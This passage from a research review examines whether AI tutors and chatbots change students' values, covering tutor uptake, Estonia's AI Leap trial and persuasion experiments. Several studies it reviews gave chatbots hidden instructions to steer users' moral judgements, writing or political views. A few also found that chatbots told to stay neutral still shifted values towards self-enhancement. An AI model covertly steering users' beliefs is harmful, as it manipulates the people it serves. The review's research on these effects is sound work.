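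The OECD found that frequent users tend to come from more advantaged families than other students, and that daily users report more curiosity. It is unclear whether AI makes students more curious or curious students use more AI, so a difference in values between heavy and light users could reflect who chooses to use AI rather than its effects.

### Low use of tutors made for schools

Students often make little use of the tutors their schools provide. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, a maths tutor that helps by text, speech and drawings on a virtual whiteboard. A school district in Arizona introduced it to 6,000 middle-school students in 2025–26. Half of them solved at least two problems a week with it, but only 6% used it for at least half an hour a week, which is 18 hours in a school year. If the girl's conversations last 20 minutes each, she spends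 48 hours a year with her tutor.

Only about 5% of students use a typical learning program as much as its makers recommend, which education researchers call the "five-percent problem". In *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*, Susanna Loeb of Stanford University says of tutors such as Amira and Khanmigo that "the take-up is very low". Part of the reason may be that students using software have no relationship with a human tutor, whom they would let down by skipping a session. The SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a brief from Loeb's colleagues at Stanford, reports that students attend more and engage more when they see the same human tutor consistently.

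Low use also makes any effect on values hard to find. Researchers usually compare all the students who were offered a tool with all those who weren't, because comparing only the keen users would bring selection back in. If a tutor affects only the students who use it regularly, then:

average effect = share who use it regularly × effect on those students

If regular use of an AI tutor raised the importance students place on achievement by 0.1 standard deviations, and 6% of students used it regularly, the average effect across all students would be 0.006 standard deviations. That is a fifth of how much a typical personal value changes in one year of adolescence, and too small for an ordinary school trial to detect.

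### What researchers have tested, and for how long

Two Stanford reviews cover most of the causal research, meaning studies with a comparison good enough to show the tool's effect. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) went through 818 papers in March and found only 20 such studies. ("K-12" means US schooling up to about age 18.) By November, Walker, Fesler and colleagues had raised the total to 52, of which 42 tested tools for students. Most of the new studies involved adults at colleges and universities.

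Many of the experiments were very short. In one, trainee teachers in Germany spent five minutes refining a research question with a chatbot. The table shows some of the longer ones, using details from the two reviews.

| What students used | Participants | Length | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated feedback on essays | about 19,000 school students in Brazil | one school year | essay scores |
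| AI tutor for Python programming | 770 high-school students in Taiwan | five months | certification test without AI |
| AI feedback on proofs and a maths chatbot | 155 university students in the US | one semester | homework and exam scores |
| Gemini's Guided Learning in maths lessons | 1,423 students in grades 7 and 8 in Sierra Leone | eight weeks | maths scores |
| AI well-being app | 486 undergraduates in the US | six weeks | resilience, belonging, loneliness, mood |

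The longer trials would reveal little about value drift even if researchers had measured students' values. The Brazilian trial predates ChatGPT and tested feedback on essays, not conversation. In the Taiwanese trial, both groups had the same AI tutor and differed only in how it ordered their exercises. If the tutor had made every student more ambitious, comparing the two groups would not have shown it.

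The results for learning are mixed. Walker and colleagues conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, though neither use helps consistently. In Sierra Leone, maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations. In Türkiye, high-school students who had practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot scored 17% lower on an exam taken without it, while a version that gave hints largely prevented this drop. An AI tutor added to a maths platform for 6,997 American students in grades 6 to 8 slowed their practice and did not improve their learning overall.

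Follow-ups were short too. Several researchers tested students again after a few days or a week, and one study of 85 Brazilian business students included a surprise test 45 days later. Walker and colleagues say it is still unknown whether learning gains last. Researchers know even less about other lasting effects.

### Motivation, persistence, trust and relationships

Walker and colleagues summarise all 52 studies and mention no measure of values. The reviews draw mostly on preprints, so they could have missed a study in a psychology journal. The studies that measured social or emotional outcomes come closest to measuring values, and their number grew from three in March to eleven in November.

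In a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues gave some of the teachers a GPT-4o chatbot for one semester, mainly to see how it would help them teach. The teachers used it mostly to generate materials, which they barely edited. Their students became less motivated to learn for its own sake and somewhat less confident, although they didn't use the chatbot themselves and nobody had told them about it. This suggests that AI can affect how students feel about learning through changes in teaching, which logs of students' own conversations with AI wouldn't record.

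Raising students' motivation directly is not easy. In Germany, Fütterer and colleagues had 241 students in grades 7 to 9 study with a chatbot, which gave some of them added prompts about why the material was useful. Compared with standard ChatGPT, the prompts did not significantly increase students' interest or effort. If a chatbot can't easily persuade students that what they are studying is useful, it may not easily change what they value in life either. But the prompts were an open attempt to persuade, which Bardi and Goodwin would expect to work poorly. At the University of Maryland, a trial randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Barshay reports that the assistant reduced students' engagement and lowered their grades, the opposite of its intended effect.

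In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 199 American college students worked with a chatbot that either gave the answer and an explanation at once or began with encouragement and hints. The students who got hints first resubmitted their work more often, a sign of persistence, and felt that the chatbot encouraged more independence, but they scored lower on the test afterwards. A developer who cared only about test scores would choose the chatbot that gave answers immediately. The idea of a hidden curriculum suggests that this choice could also teach students something about effort, though one session can't show whether it does.

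Students may be more open to a tutor they find credible. In a class of 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer questions themselves before consulting AI rated it less credible than those who could use it freely. A school could therefore reduce students' trust in a tutor just by changing when they use it.

The evidence on relationships comes mostly from apps built for emotional support. After two weeks of daily conversations with AI companions, university students felt more capable in social situations than students who kept a journal. The well-being app in the table improved students' sense of belonging and reduced loneliness, but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. As Walker and colleagues point out, these tools have a different purpose from tutors, so the results don't show how routine study with AI affects students' relationships.

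No trial in the reviews measured whether students with an AI tutor grow closer to their teachers or more distant from them. In Estonia, 950 upper-secondary students discussed how AI affects learning and relationships. They most often said that it can't replace teachers and classmates, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Noored tahavad tehisaru kasutamiseks selgeid kokkuleppeid* (2026). Students could believe this and still ask their teachers fewer questions than they used to.

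In PISA, students who never use AI to summarise, draft or research say they seek help more than those who occasionally use it for these tasks. But students who often use AI "to help me learn" say they seek help more than those who never do. These results only partly support the worry that an AI tutor replaces conversations with friends and teachers. The OECD warns that its data can't show cause and effect. Students who readily ask people for help may also readily ask a chatbot.

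None of these outcomes measures what students value. Two students who persist equally with chemistry would get the same score for persistence, even if one wants the top mark and the other wants to become a nurse. If the first student came to care more about patients and less about marks, her score might not change.

### Estonia's AI Leap

The largest study now under way of students using an AI tutor is in Estonia. AI Leap, a national programme launched in 2025, covered all 154 upper-secondary schools in its first year, with about 20,000 students in grades 10 and 11. Its app runs on ChatGPT but behaves differently. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, if a student requests an essay about Greek gods, the app's first reply is a question about what the essay is for. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for how the app should behave, such as prompting students to find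 their own mistakes.

Students got the app in late January 2026. By March, 7,700 had activated accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, or fewer than one in five of all students in the programme. These figures cover the first two months, when some schools had trouble getting started. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that a sceptical visitor who interviewed 33 students and teachers at five schools found that people at some schools didn't know how to create an account.

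AI Leap planned to expand to vocational schools and new 10th-graders in September 2026, for a total of 38,000 students, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Its chief operations officer told Irish politicians that the programme is waiting for an impact study before it offers the app to younger children, the Irish Examiner reported in *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app*. The programme also has an independent risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics.

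The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are studying the app in a randomised trial, with results due by the end of 2026. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) says that nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 will take part over several months. The researchers are using the trial to test OpenAI's Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, a set of tools for following the same learners over time. Software finds the moments in a conversation when a student is learning, scores them and tracks how the student's behaviour changes. The suite covers five capabilities:

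| Capability | What it means |
|---|---|
| Autonomous motivation | how far students shape their own studies instead of following the model's direction |
| Productive engagement | how often, how variedly and how well they interact with the model to learn |
| Task persistence | how far they keep working through difficult problems |
| Metacognition | how often and how well they plan, monitor and reflect on their studying |
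| Recall | how accurately they remember material from earlier conversations |

Students also take standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking, creativity and memory, and schools can add exam results or attendance. None of these measures covers values, but a short questionnaire could. Autonomous motivation describes what students do in a conversation, so it differs from self-direction, the similar-sounding value in Schwartz's theory. For example, a student who values independence highly may still follow the tutor's plan the night before an exam.

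OpenAI intends to use these measurements to improve its models as well as to study them. Suppose a new version of the tutor gets students to persist longer by reminding them how much competition there is for university places. Their persistence scores would rise, and OpenAI might reasonably keep the change. If the reminders also made students more competitive, none of the suite's measurements would show it.

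### A three-year course and three English trials

A study of programming students seems at first to offer the long-term evidence that the trials lack. In *Three Years With Classroom AI In Introductory Programming*, Ma, Li and colleagues studied a Python course with AI support from 2023 to 2025, using questionnaires, course results and students' conversations with the AI. Using AI became normal, and students changed how they asked for help and what they expected from the assistant.

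But each year's class was made up of different students, so the study shows how the students of 2025 differed from those of 2023, not how anyone changed after three years with AI. The later students had also grown up with ChatGPT for longer, so even if they had been more ambitious, the course might not have been the cause.

New trials in England will follow the same pupils, though only for weeks. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools, announced three for spring and summer 2027:

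- The research company Verian will compare Google Gemini's guided mode with the usual maths homework support for six weeks, with Year 9 pupils (aged 13 to 14) in up to 51 schools.
- The Behavioural Insights Team will compare guided chatbots, standard chatbots and revision without AI in Year 10 science, in up to 63 schools. Pupils will take a test without AI one or two weeks after a revision session.
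- The University of Leeds and its partners will compare Year 9 biology lessons with and without AI in up to 20 schools. They will test pupils again about three weeks later and examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI.

The trials should help schools decide how to use chatbots for homework and revision. But they will mainly measure knowledge and retention, and even the six-week trial will last less than a fortieth as long as the girl's seven years with her tutor.

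### School apps and general chatbots

The logs of a school's AI tutor record only what happens in that app, so low use there doesn't show that students talk to AI too little for it to affect their values. A student who opens the app twice a term may study with ChatGPT every evening. Before AI Leap began, between 64% and 90% of Estonian students already used commercial tools for schoolwork, according to Apolitical. The programme's head, Ivo Visak, says in Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) that younger pupils, who are not yet in the programme, also use AI on a massive scale.

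Some schools provide students with a general chatbot. Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026) reports that Miami-Dade in Florida has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students. Accelerate has commissioned studies of AI tools that cover about 21,000 American students, but they are designed to test whether students learn more, not whether their values change.

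Students' use of general chatbots also weakens the comparisons in trials. Suppose students without a school's app study with ChatGPT for 40 hours a year, while students with the app spend 10 hours on it and 35 on ChatGPT. A trial comparing the two groups tests the effect of five more hours with AI and a partial switch from one chatbot to another. If both groups ended up with the same values, the app probably had little effect beyond what ChatGPT was already having, but the trial wouldn't show how much, if at all, the 40 hours that both groups spent with AI had changed their values.

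## Experiments on values and moral judgement after one conversation

The tutoring trials did not measure values, but a few experiments have measured people's values or moral judgements before and after a session with a chatbot. The participants were adults and none was using an AI tutor, so the results are evidence about how one conversation can affect a person's values, not about tutoring.

### Attempts to change values before chatbots

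Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, in which psychologists tried to change people's values. Most of the experiments were done with university students, and more than half tried to strengthen only self-transcendence. The effects were small to medium on average, which by convention means a *d* of roughly 0.2 to 0.5.

Some methods required very little of participants. Ye and Ng showed 179 students in China, who were familiar with both Chinese and Western culture, ten pictures linked to one culture or the other. Students who saw the Western pictures then rated self-enhancement and openness to change higher (*d* = 0.40), while those who saw the Chinese pictures rated self-transcendence and conservation higher (*d* = 0.43).

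The best evidence that a single session can have a lasting effect comes from the half-hour exercise on benevolence by Arieli and colleagues, which had an effect of 0.43 after four weeks. In a separate experiment with 36 students, half of whom did the exercise, the effect was 0.53 immediately afterwards. The two figures come from different people, so the difference between them doesn't show how much the effect fades in a month. Both samples were also small, so either figure could be far from the true effect.

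Russo and colleagues found only one other study that checked whether a change lasted. Hirose asked participants in Japan to imagine how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values. Their ratings of the values rose immediately, but three months later only protection of the environment, social justice and social order were still rated higher. Russo and colleagues suspect that Japanese politics at the time reinforced the last two. They also warn that failed experiments often go unpublished, so the typical effect may be smaller than the published effects.

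### A conversation with a neutral chatbot

In all those experiments, the researchers set out to change values. Rahman and colleagues tested something closer to an ordinary chat, in which the chatbot wasn't told to change anyone's values. In each of three rounds, 200 American adults read a dilemma from a real Reddit post, wrote at least 30 words of advice to the person facing it, and then answered part of the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

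In all three dilemmas, a person's own interests conflict with their ties to other people. One person has been offered a better job in another city, but their partner prefers to stay. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wants him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old has signed a tenancy agreement for a place two hours away from the younger sibling he looks after.

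Only the second round differed between groups. Fifty people each were randomly assigned to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and could move on after sending five messages or reaching a ten-minute limit. All three chatbots had the same instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The instructions named no particular values. The remaining 50 people read a fixed, AI-compiled text of about 350 words that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

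The researchers split the questionnaire into three sets of 19 portraits so that nobody saw the same portrait twice, and they varied the order of the sets and the dilemmas. From the centred scores they calculated one main number:

personal focus = average of self-enhancement and openness − average of self-transcendence and conservation

As in the study of economics students, the researchers compared changes between groups, here by subtracting the readers' change from that of the chatbot users. Relative to the readers, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). The differences between the three chatbots were small enough to be due to chance. Before the conversation, every group placed the two social categories of values slightly above the personal ones, but afterwards the three chatbot groups placed the personal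 ones higher.

These effects are about as large as the one Ye and Ng produced with ten pictures. They are surprising mainly because the chatbots had instructions to stay neutral. Telling a tutor not to take sides may therefore not be enough to make it neutral.

Nearly all of the shift came from self-enhancement, meaning how much people said success and status mattered to them. It rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points among people who had talked to a chatbot, compared with the readers. The centred score for self-transcendence, which covers concern for other people, fell mostly because of the centring, since the raw ratings fell by at most 0.2 points.

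### How the shift faded

In the third round nobody used AI, and the gap in personal focus between chatters and readers shrank to between −0.06 and +0.08 points. About a third of this change came from the readers, whose personal focus rose slightly as they worked through another dilemma. The rest came from the chatters, whose personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points. The round took about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly, as we would expect of value activation.

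A small part of the effect could have survived. With 50 people per group, each of these estimates has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point, or 0.3 standard deviations. This experiment therefore could not have detected a leftover effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is as much as one of the fast-changing values shifts in a year of adolescence.

Although the chatters moved in the same direction, their rankings of values did not become more alike. People who start with different values and shift by the same amount remain as far apart as before. By the third round, the chatters differed less from one another in how sharply they separated their most important values from their least important ones, while the readers had grown more varied. The chatters' written advice did not converge either. Each person borrowed some words and ideas from their own chatbot, but the dilemma they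 were writing about explained far more of the variation in the advice than their group did. People who liked or trusted their chatbot more did not shift further.

The cause of the shift is less clear. The chatters spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second round and the readers about nine, so some of the effect could come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. Unlike the fixed text, the chatbots could also raise new considerations. Nobody did the second round without AI, so the experiment can't show whether reading the text also caused a shift.

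Participants also filled in the questionnaire right after a dilemma each time. In an experiment by Howes and Gifford, which Russo and colleagues describe, people's ratings of environmental protection and economic gain varied with the scenario they had just read. The chatters may likewise have been reporting what seemed important in the dilemma about the job offer or the stepfather, more than what they care about in general. Rahman and colleagues did not score which side the advice took, so we don't know whether the shift changed anyone's recommendation.

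For a student with a tutor, the nearest equivalent is a conversation about which subject to drop or whether to miss a friend's birthday. Because these decisions are her own, she could be either more open to new considerations or surer of her own view. Most homework involves no conflict between people's interests, so the same shift is less likely there.

### Persuasion about particular scenarios

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an effect on moral judgement that lasted two weeks. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each eight short scenarios, such as a judge who takes a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, or a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants rated how immoral each action was, from 1 (not at all)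 to 9 (extremely).

After each rating, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four of the scenarios, the chatbot discussed the scenario and had hidden instructions to change the participant's rating. It steered participants towards leniency if they had answered above 5 and towards strictness if they had answered below 5. If the answer was exactly 5, the direction was random. For the other four scenarios, participants chatted about something harmless, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They then rated the scenario again, and 47 of them rated all eight once more about two weeks later.

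| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot steered towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot steered towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Harmless chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot steered them and did not move back. Teng and colleagues report very large effect sizes (*d*), from 0.7 to 1.6 immediately afterwards and above 1 two weeks later. But they sorted the scenarios by whether the first rating was high or low, which reduces the spread within each set and so makes *d* larger. Dividing instead by the spread of ratings in the harmless-chat condition gives an immediate effect of about 0.4 for leniency and 1.0 for strictness.

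The bigger problem is that the chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and regression to the mean would also move them that way. Suppose a student's rating of the teacher with the ruler wavers between 4 and 6 from day to day. If she happens to say 6, the chatbot argues for leniency, and if she says 4, it argues for strictness. Either way, her next rating will probably be closer to 5, so the chatbot will seem to have persuaded her even if she ignored it.

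*The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* (Yu and Chen, 2015) showed how convincing this illusion can be. Thirteen students rated the attractiveness of 280 faces. They were told that a group's average rating would appear on the screen after they rated each face, but that they wouldn't be able to see it. Half an hour later they rated the faces again. A standard analysis suggested that they had moved towards the group's ratings, which was impossible. When Yu and Chen compared only faces with similar first ratings, the effect disappeared. *Assessing and correcting for regression toward the mean in deviance-induced social conformity* (Schnuerch, Schnuerch and Gibbons, 2015) confirmed the flaw in this kind of experiment, but found that some genuine conformity remained after correcting for it.

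Comparison with the harmless chats doesn't by itself rule out regression to the mean. First ratings in that condition were a mixture of high and low ones that averaged about 5.5, so the average would hardly move if the high ones drifted down and the low ones drifted up. Teng and colleagues therefore also compared the steered ratings with harmless-chat ratings that had started on the same side of 5. The steered ratings moved over the five minutes of conversation, while the matching ones did not. This is good evidence that regression doesn't explain the immediate effect.

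The two-week result is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high ratings from the harmless chats fell significantly, as expected from regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had steered downwards did not fall significantly further. Teng and colleagues conclude that the persuasion lasted, and they describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, although the steered ratings did not change significantly in that time. Part of the gap had also closed, and because this check starts from the second rating, it cannot show how much of the total change would have happened without persuasion.

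The conditions also differed in what participants discussed. They spent five minutes discussing the scenarios on which the chatbot tried to shift their judgements, but talked about cats and dogs after reading the others. Thinking for five minutes about a judge's friendship with a defendant might make people's judgements less extreme, whoever they talk to. A chatbot that discussed the same scenarios without steering participants would have been a better comparison.

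Despite the paper's title, the experiment measured judgements of particular acts, which are closer to attitudes than to values. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, but the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings was small and had disappeared two weeks later.

### Rules against outcomes

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the regression problem by randomly choosing which way the chatbot argued. They built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and one that aimed for the most well-being overall. In the first of two experiments, 124 adults answered 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two chatbots and answered again. Two weeks after that, they answered alone again.

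The dilemmas came in two kinds. In ten of them a harmful act does a great deal of good, and in the other ten a similar act does little good. Comparing a person's answers to the two kinds gives separate scores for concern with outcomes and concern with rules:

outcome score = share of acts rejected when they do little good − share rejected when they do much good

rule score = share rejected when they do much good ÷ (1 − outcome score)

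Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts that do little good and five of the ten that do much good. The outcome score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the rule score is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.83. If the outcome-focused chatbot persuades this person to accept two more of the acts that do much good, the outcome score rises to 0.6, while the rule score falls only to 0.75. The method can therefore show whether a chatbot made people care more about outcomes or less about rules.

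Each chatbot strengthened the kind of reasoning it used and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the rule score and 0.98 on the outcome score. Two weeks later the differences were 0.53 and 0.73, about 60% and 75% of their original size. This is much stronger evidence for an effect lasting two weeks than Teng and colleagues have, although about a fifth of recruits dropped out before the end.

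These conversations were also more intensive than most. Participants exchanged about 50 messages each with a chatbot that argued from the same principle 20 times in one session. At the follow-up, they answered the same dilemmas they had already discussed, so they may have remembered particular arguments without adopting the principle behind them.

In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues tested whether the effect spread to subjects the chatbot hadn't mentioned. They randomly assigned 274 Americans to one of the two chatbots or to answering the dilemmas alone, then asked them about 11 proposed policies, including compulsory organ donation, a ban on most gun ownership and the use of torture on terrorists. People who had talked to the rule-minded chatbot relied more on rules, which was associated with lower support for nearly all the policies, typically left-wing and right-wing alike.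 The outcome-minded chatbot had no such effect. Lyu and colleagues think that people who worry about breaking moral rules would rather leave the law as it is.

The evidence for a link to policy views is weaker than the evidence for a change in reasoning. The researchers randomised the chatbots but could not randomise how much each person came to rely on rules, so their estimates of how that reliance affected policy views depend on a statistical model. They also asked about the policies in the same session, when the dilemmas were still fresh in people's minds.

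Schwartz's values do not cover whether a person relies on rules or on outcomes to make moral judgements. Two people can care equally about the welfare of others and still disagree about whether it is ever right to harm one person to save five.

### Why one effect faded and others lasted

The experiments differed in what the chatbots did and what people rated afterwards, which may explain why one effect disappeared within minutes while others were still visible after two weeks.

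| Experiment | What the chatbot did | What people rated later | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | helped people think without recommending anything | general values, after a new dilemma | almost gone after one task |
| Teng and colleagues | steered ratings towards the middle | the same scenarios | still visible after two weeks, perhaps partly through regression |
| Lyu and colleagues | argued from one moral principle | the same dilemmas | more than half left after two weeks |

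Memory could explain much of the contrast. When people read about the judge and the defendant for a third time, the scenario can remind them of what they concluded after the chatbot's arguments. A general question about how much success matters doesn't remind them of that, and by then a new dilemma has made them think of other things. If memory is the explanation, a tutor's advice about missing a friend's birthday could influence how a student judges that kind of choice for weeks without changing how she ranks achievement and benevolence.

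Persuasion could explain it too. A chatbot that argues for one side gives people reasons they can remember afterwards, whereas a neutral one may only direct their attention. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters more.

People may also go along with a machine without being convinced. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT's advice changed people's moral judgements whether or not it came with an argument. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) put people in virtual reality with a group of avatars that disagreed with them about someone's moral character. Participants changed their earlier private judgement 28% of the time, and it made no difference whether they thought humans or AI controlled the avatars. Such conformity could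 inflate ratings that people give during or just after a conversation, but it is a poorer explanation for the answers that Lyu and colleagues collected two weeks later, when participants worked alone.

### Children and students

There seems to be no published experiment in which school pupils talked to a chatbot and then answered a values questionnaire. Researchers who give chatbots to pupils usually study learning. EU Policy Lab's *When AI meets classroom* (2025), for instance, describes two experiments in which 122 pupils from two European schools used a chatbot to estimate the value of coins in a jar and to do school exercises.

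A few projects have used AI in lessons or discussions about ethics, but they measured how students talked or rated themselves. In *When machines join the moral circle*, 217 university students discussed a dilemma about a self-driving car in groups of three, some with a supportive AI teammate and some with one that disagreed. The researchers analysed the groups' moral language and arguments. In *Unpacking student engagement with everyday ethics in GenAI mediated dialogue*, Lakshmi, Thakare and colleagues built a chatbot to help students discuss dilemmas and reflect on their values, and studied how students engaged with it.

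*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that people who discussed technology design in a group with AI agents rated themselves as more aware of ethical issues afterwards. One participant said that just having the chance to discuss ethics had this effect, so the AI may not have been essential. People can also become more aware of ethical issues without changing which values they put first.

Some people already worry that chatbots make children more selfish. Education Week (2026) describes an experiment on chatbots that give flattering advice. One researcher said that such advice makes users more self-centred and that the implications could be more serious for children and teenagers. A third-grade teacher in New York has noticed that pupils who use chatbots for emotional support are less willing to sort out problems with one another. These concerns are consistent with the shift towards self-enhancement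 that Rahman and colleagues measured. However, the researcher was only predicting the effect on children, and the pupils who turn to chatbots may already have found their classmates difficult.

Young children change their moral judgements under social pressure. Lee and Song (2024), in *The influence of observers on children's conformity in moral judgment behavior*, showed three-year-olds pictures of kind acts and then let them hear other people give the opposite of the obvious answer. The children were more likely to go along with the group when somebody was watching. The study didn't involve AI, and a three-year-old's wish to agree with a group is weak evidence of how a 14-year-old alone with a laptop would respond.

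The closest evidence on teenagers comes from the classroom experiment with scenes from *Into the Wild*, the only experiment with adolescents in the review by Russo and colleagues. Among 154 German pupils aged 13 to 15, the scenes raised universalism by 0.40 standard deviations and lowered conservation by 0.53. These effects are about as large as those found in university students, so this one experiment gives no sign that teenagers' values are much easier to change in a single sitting.

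## Whether the effects of chatbots last or add up

If the effect of one conversation disappears before the next, a thousand conversations will change a student no more than one does. Rahman and colleagues found that a shift in values had almost disappeared within minutes. But Teng and colleagues found that moral judgements of particular acts still differed after two weeks. Larger experiments on opinions and beliefs have followed people for up to ten months. Most used chatbots instructed to argue for one side, so they show how long deliberate persuasion lasts. A tutor that isn't trying to persuade would probably have weaker effects.

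### Conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then talked for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions to talk them out of it. The others discussed an unrelated topic with the same model. In the first of two experiments, belief, rated from 0 to 100, fell by 16.8 points more in the persuasion group than in the control group. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more.

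The researchers followed up with the people in the first experiment after ten days and after two months, and belief had not risen significantly either time. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the average effect would still have been 12.7 points.

These figures come from the original analysis, which contained errors. The researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding mistake added stray rows to the public data, as Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and stayed lower for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two independent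 experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

Belief in a conspiracy theory may be unusually easy to change permanently, because the theory makes claims that evidence can refute. Someone who learns why the flag seemed to wave on the moon can still remember the explanation two months later. No fact refutes the view that success matters more than friendship, so a student who adopted or gave up that view would have less to remind her why she changed her mind.

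The effect was also much weaker on beliefs that the chatbot hadn't discussed. In the original analysis of the first experiment, belief in 15 widespread conspiracy theories fell by only about 3 points among people who talked to the persuasive chatbot. Values are broader than any one belief, so a chatbot that changes a student's mind about one question may barely affect the student's values.

### Political opinions

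Changes in political opinion fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to AI models instructed to persuade them on a political issue. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. When the researchers questioned people from the first of three experiments again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

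In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. They followed up after a longer gap, between five and ten months and close to ten for most people, with 2,782 of those whom the AI models or the humans had tried to persuade. The AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale, about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

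The same researchers tested whether AI could persuade people to give away money. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to a persuasive AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had chatted about something else. When they were asked to donate again about four and a half months later, the conversation had no detectable effect, so there is no sign that it made them lastingly more generous.

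### Assistants that suggest what to write

A tutor's work is more like helping with an essay than arguing about politics. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue that social media is good in one group and bad in the other.

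In a study reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), people who used an AI writing assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion. The researchers made the assistant strongly one-sided to find out how much influence was possible, so an ordinary assistant would probably have less.

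*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the topics included standardised testing and the death penalty. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Warning some participants about the bias before they wrote did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others afterwards, as Williams-Ceci explains in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Teaching students that AI can be biased may therefore not protect them from this kind of influence.

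Biased suggestions also changed opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. This fits Bardi and Goodwin's idea of consistency maintenance, in which people come to believe what they have argued for. It also suggests that accepting a tutor's phrases while writing an argument may be enough to influence a student, even if the student doesn't compose it from scratch.

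In both studies, participants gave their opinions in a survey after the writing task. The results therefore show that suggestions can shift opinions, but not whether the shift would last until the next essay.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the best test of whether small influences build up, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups and paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week for another eight weeks.

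One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 0.07. The single open conversation moved opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. Participants also answered one question about basic income every week. There was no detectable effect on their answers in any week and no clear sign that the effect was growing.

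Hidden persuasion had little effect partly because there was so little of it. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. When the chatbot did mention it, the sentences naming it typically totaled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument.

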